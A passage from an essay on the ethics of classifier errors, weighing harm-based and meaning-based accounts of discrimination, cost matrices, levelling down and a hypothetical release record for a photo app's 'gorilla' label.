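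*Is Discrimination Harmful?* raises an unusual objection to the harm-based view. If a discriminatory act kills its victim, no one is left to be worse off, unless one accepts a controversial theory about how death harms the dead. The paper argues that accounts based on meaning or mental states avoid this problem. A classifier's error could lead to such a case, since a false gun alarm could end in a shooting. But most people are far surer that being killed harms the victim than they are of any theory that denies it, so the objection probably shows a gap in the metaphysics more than a reason to stop counting harms. Hellman's view also faces a difficulty here, because harm is the obvious explanation for why a demeaning killing is so much worse than a demeaning remark.

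The two views agree about most errors that reach users but differ over hidden ones, such as an animal tag that a company's software attaches to Black faces internally and never displays. If the tag affects no one, it isn't wrong under the harm-based view but could still be wrong under Hellman's. Regulators may not have to choose between the views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination discusses the possibility that the law exists to prevent harm and doesn't need to match the morality of discrimination.

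### Can many slight insults outweigh one armed arrest?

A photo app with a billion users could insult two million of them in a year, while a gun detector's false alarm leads police to handcuff one innocent boy at gunpoint. If an insult counts as 1 unit of harm and the arrest as a million, the app does twice as much harm. This argument assumes that each insult does some harm and that harms to different people add up. Anyone who accepts both premises must accept that enough insults outweigh any arrest, however large a finite harm they assign to the arrest.

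Critics usually reject adding up different people's harms. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man trapped in a television transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should help him at once, however many people are watching, because each viewer's complaint is much weaker than the trapped man's. By the same reasoning, no one the app insulted has a complaint as strong as the boy's.

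People often accept small risks of terrible outcomes for small benefits, which is a problem for this reply. Towns allow cars, mostly for trips that aren't urgent, although some pedestrians will die. If minor benefits to many could never outweigh a grave harm to one person, such choices would be wrong. Perhaps it matters that the man in the transmitter room is already suffering, while the pedestrian is one of many people who each face a tiny risk. A school that buys a gun detector looks more like the town, because it imposes a small risk on every pupil, at least until the police arrive and a particular pupil is in danger.

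The arithmetic may also understate the harm of the insults. Katzman and colleagues argue that representational harm affects the standing of a whole group, and therefore every member, including those who never see the label. If so, adding up two million separate small upsets is the wrong way to measure it. This doesn't make an insult as bad as a gun pointed at a child, but it does make the total harm from insults harder to estimate.

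Different companies make the two products, so in practice nobody has to trade one error for the other. But somebody with a single budget, such as a regulator or a large company's safety team, has to decide which to investigate first. Putting the arrest first seems right even to many people who think that harms add up, because one good fix to how alerts reach the police could prevent it, while the two million insults may have thousands of separate causes.

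### Who sets the costs?

Russell thinks Google would have found it very hard to set a cost for every error in advance. Software could ask its designers about the most important ones, such as whether it is worse to call a dog a cat or to call a person an animal. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* recommends setting costs with experts in the task. That is sensible for a medical test, but the experts on a system are often not the people harmed by its errors. For example, police chiefs chose the threshold for British face searches, and the strangers whose photos came up had no say.

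Even an expert can get the accounting wrong. Elkan gives the example of a cost matrix published with a set of German loan records. It assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a bad borrower, 1 to refusing a good one and 5 to lending to a bad one. Refusing either borrower leaves the bank with the same money, so those two entries should be equal. The 1 is the profit that a good loan would have brought, and it should be entered as a gain from lending. The mistake doesn't change the decision about any one applicant, but it distorts totals. If the bank refuses one good and one bad borrower and lends to one of each, it ends up 8 worse off than if it had made four good loans, but the published matrix puts the difference at 6. The same mistake could mislead a company that compared this year's total cost with last year's if the mix of cases had changed.

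People can choose a classifier even when they disagree about the cost of each error. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) proposes choosing the one whose worst result across all plausible cost matrices is least bad. The method needs only the highest and lowest plausible cost of each error. If reasonable people put the cost of a degrading error between 1,000 and 100,000, labeller A's total cost is 50,000 throughout that range, while labeller B's runs from about 23,000 to 122,000. The method selects A because its highest total is lower.

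This method is pessimistic because it ignores the lower end of the range. Averaging over the range is less pessimistic, but the result depends on how likely each value is assumed to be. If every value between 1,000 and 100,000 is equally likely, the average is 50,500 and A is still better. If the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that one between 1,000 and 10,000 is as likely as one between 10,000 and 100,000, the average falls to about 21,500 and B is better. Writing down a range still requires a judgement, but it lets other people see that judgement and argue with it.

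### Should reported offence count, and would people do any better?

One way to estimate the harm of an error is to ask people how much it upsets them. The experiments on gendered labels showed a problem with this, since some men objected most to errors that put lipstick on a man. On Hellman's account, offence doesn't settle whether a label is demeaning, because a label can demean people who don't notice and offend people it doesn't demean. On the harm-based view, the upset counts unless there is a reason to exclude it. Russell suggests one in his slides, which is to give no weight to preferences that come from sadism, pride or envy. But a rating alone doesn't show why someone was upset, so reported offence is best treated as a reason to look into an error, and people's explanations should count for more than their ratings.

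Defenders of a classifier often reply that human judges are worse, and they may well be right about some tasks. Students in laboratory tests mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Black face, and witnesses can identify the wrong man. But the comparison has to weigh the harm of human and machine errors on the same scale. Suppose that people make 1,000 ordinary errors on 10,000 photos and a machine makes 100, one of which is degrading. If the degrading error does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the machine makes a tenth as many errors but does about ten times as much harm.

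A fair assessment also compares the machine with what would actually happen without it. Without automatic labels, Alciné would have tagged his own photos or left them untagged, and he would not have called his friend a gorilla. Without a gun detector, nobody would be watching most school cameras, so the detector helps if it finds guns in time, but a false alarm creates a danger where there was none. A machine has one advantage over a biased employee, because its maker can test it on thousands of cases and correct every copy at once, although every copy repeats the error until then.

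### Does equal treatment just make things worse for everyone?

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt et al., 2023) criticises defining fairness as a small gap between groups. Developers can close a gap by improving results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the better-served group. The second method, which philosophers call *levelling down*, is often easier. One of the paper's examples is cancer screening. If a program finds 90% of the cancers in one group and 70% in another, its developers could equalise the rates by making it miss more cancers in the first group. This would cause more deaths in that group without helping anyone in the second.

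A company that replaced labeller B with labeller A to equalise its error rates would also be levelling down, since the minority's error rate would rise from 4% to 5%. British police could level down in face search by lowering the threshold for white people until the software wrongly matched them as often as it does Black people.

Levelling down, which means making a classifier worse for the group it serves better, is easier to defend where people compete for the same thing. If a hiring filter wrongly rejects 30% of the qualified applicants from one group and 10% from another, rejecting more of the second group frees interviews for the first. Cancer patients and owners of photo albums don't compete in this way, so worse results for one group don't help the other. A more political defence is that companies fix faults faster when the faults affect most of their customers. That may be true, but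 it means harming the majority to put pressure on the company, which might withdraw the product instead of fixing it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rates instead. A health service could require the program to find at least 85% of the cancers in every group, and the developers would have to improve it for the second group without changing its results for the first. This directs effort to the people whom the system serves badly. But a minimum permits any gap above it, somebody has to choose the figure, and a developer who can't reach it has to decide whether to release nothing, which may be the worst result for both groups.

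### When removing a label erases a group

Blocking "gorilla" did little harm because hardly anyone needs the label, as Margaret Mitchell argued in defence of the block. Other labels are more useful. Suppose that withholding "menorah" from a photo of one does 50 units of harm and misapplying it does 500. The rule then allows the label whenever the chance of a mistake is below about 9%. A company that blocked every sensitive label in the same way would be using the wrong harm values for most of them.

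Katzman and colleagues describe several remedies that conflict with each other in this way. Deleting all labels for social groups stops a tagger from sorting people by appearance. But a photo of suffragists marching might then get only "people", "walking" and "street", which leaves out why they were marching. Making the labels for Black and white football players equally common removes a stereotype but can hide real differences in how the two groups live. Filters cause similar problems. When the social network Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities.

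Katzman and colleagues think the appropriate remedy can depend at least partly on the setting. A social network might remove a label to avoid insulting anyone, because its users can see the photos for themselves. The makers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might keep the same label and accept more mistakes, because their users have no other way to know what is there. The two companies could use the same model with different cost matrices. A developer who sells one labelling service to both can't choose a single matrix that suits them, and would do better to supply probabilities and let each customer apply its own matrix.

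### What to record before release

Researchers rarely report results in a form that would help with these decisions. Flores and colleagues used an AI model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. One was FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness and accountability, where more than half of the papers used it. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, accuracy counts a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

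One recommendation is to judge a classifier over a range of plausible assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), is one tool for this. It equals the classifier's average harm over every possible ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, assuming that users set the best threshold for each ratio. Since many of those ratios are absurd, another version of the score averages only over a chosen range. This method covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes that the base rate is the same in testing and in use, so a developer has to check the base rate separately.

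A release record based on this work would include the range of harm an error could cause, the base rate, and the evidence that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The failures at Kenwood High School and in British police forces suggest that it should also include who receives each output and who can change the threshold. The entries below are from a hypothetical record for restoring the label "gorilla" to a photo app.

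| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What the output sets off, and who bears each error | A tag in a private album. The person in the photo bears a wrong tag, and a zoo visitor bears a missing one. |
| Range of costs, and who agreed to it | A wrong tag on a person is 1,000 to 100,000 times as bad as a missing tag. A panel that included Black users from outside the company set the range. |
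| Base rate in use | About 10,000 photos of people for each photo of a gorilla |
| Evidence for the probabilities | 30,000 photos near the cut-off score, checked by hand |
| Results by group | How often photos of people at each skin tone get the tag, with margins of error |
| Errors ruled out by design | No animal tag if a separate program finds a person |
| Cost of withholding the label | Users can't search for gorillas. No group of people loses a label it depends on. |
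| Who may change the threshold | A named manager, who must write down the expected change in each kind of error |
| What ends the release | One confirmed tag on a person |

When the British police went back to a lower setting, the entry about changing the threshold would have required a named official to write down how many more people the searches would wrongly return, from which groups, and how many useful leads the police expected to gain.
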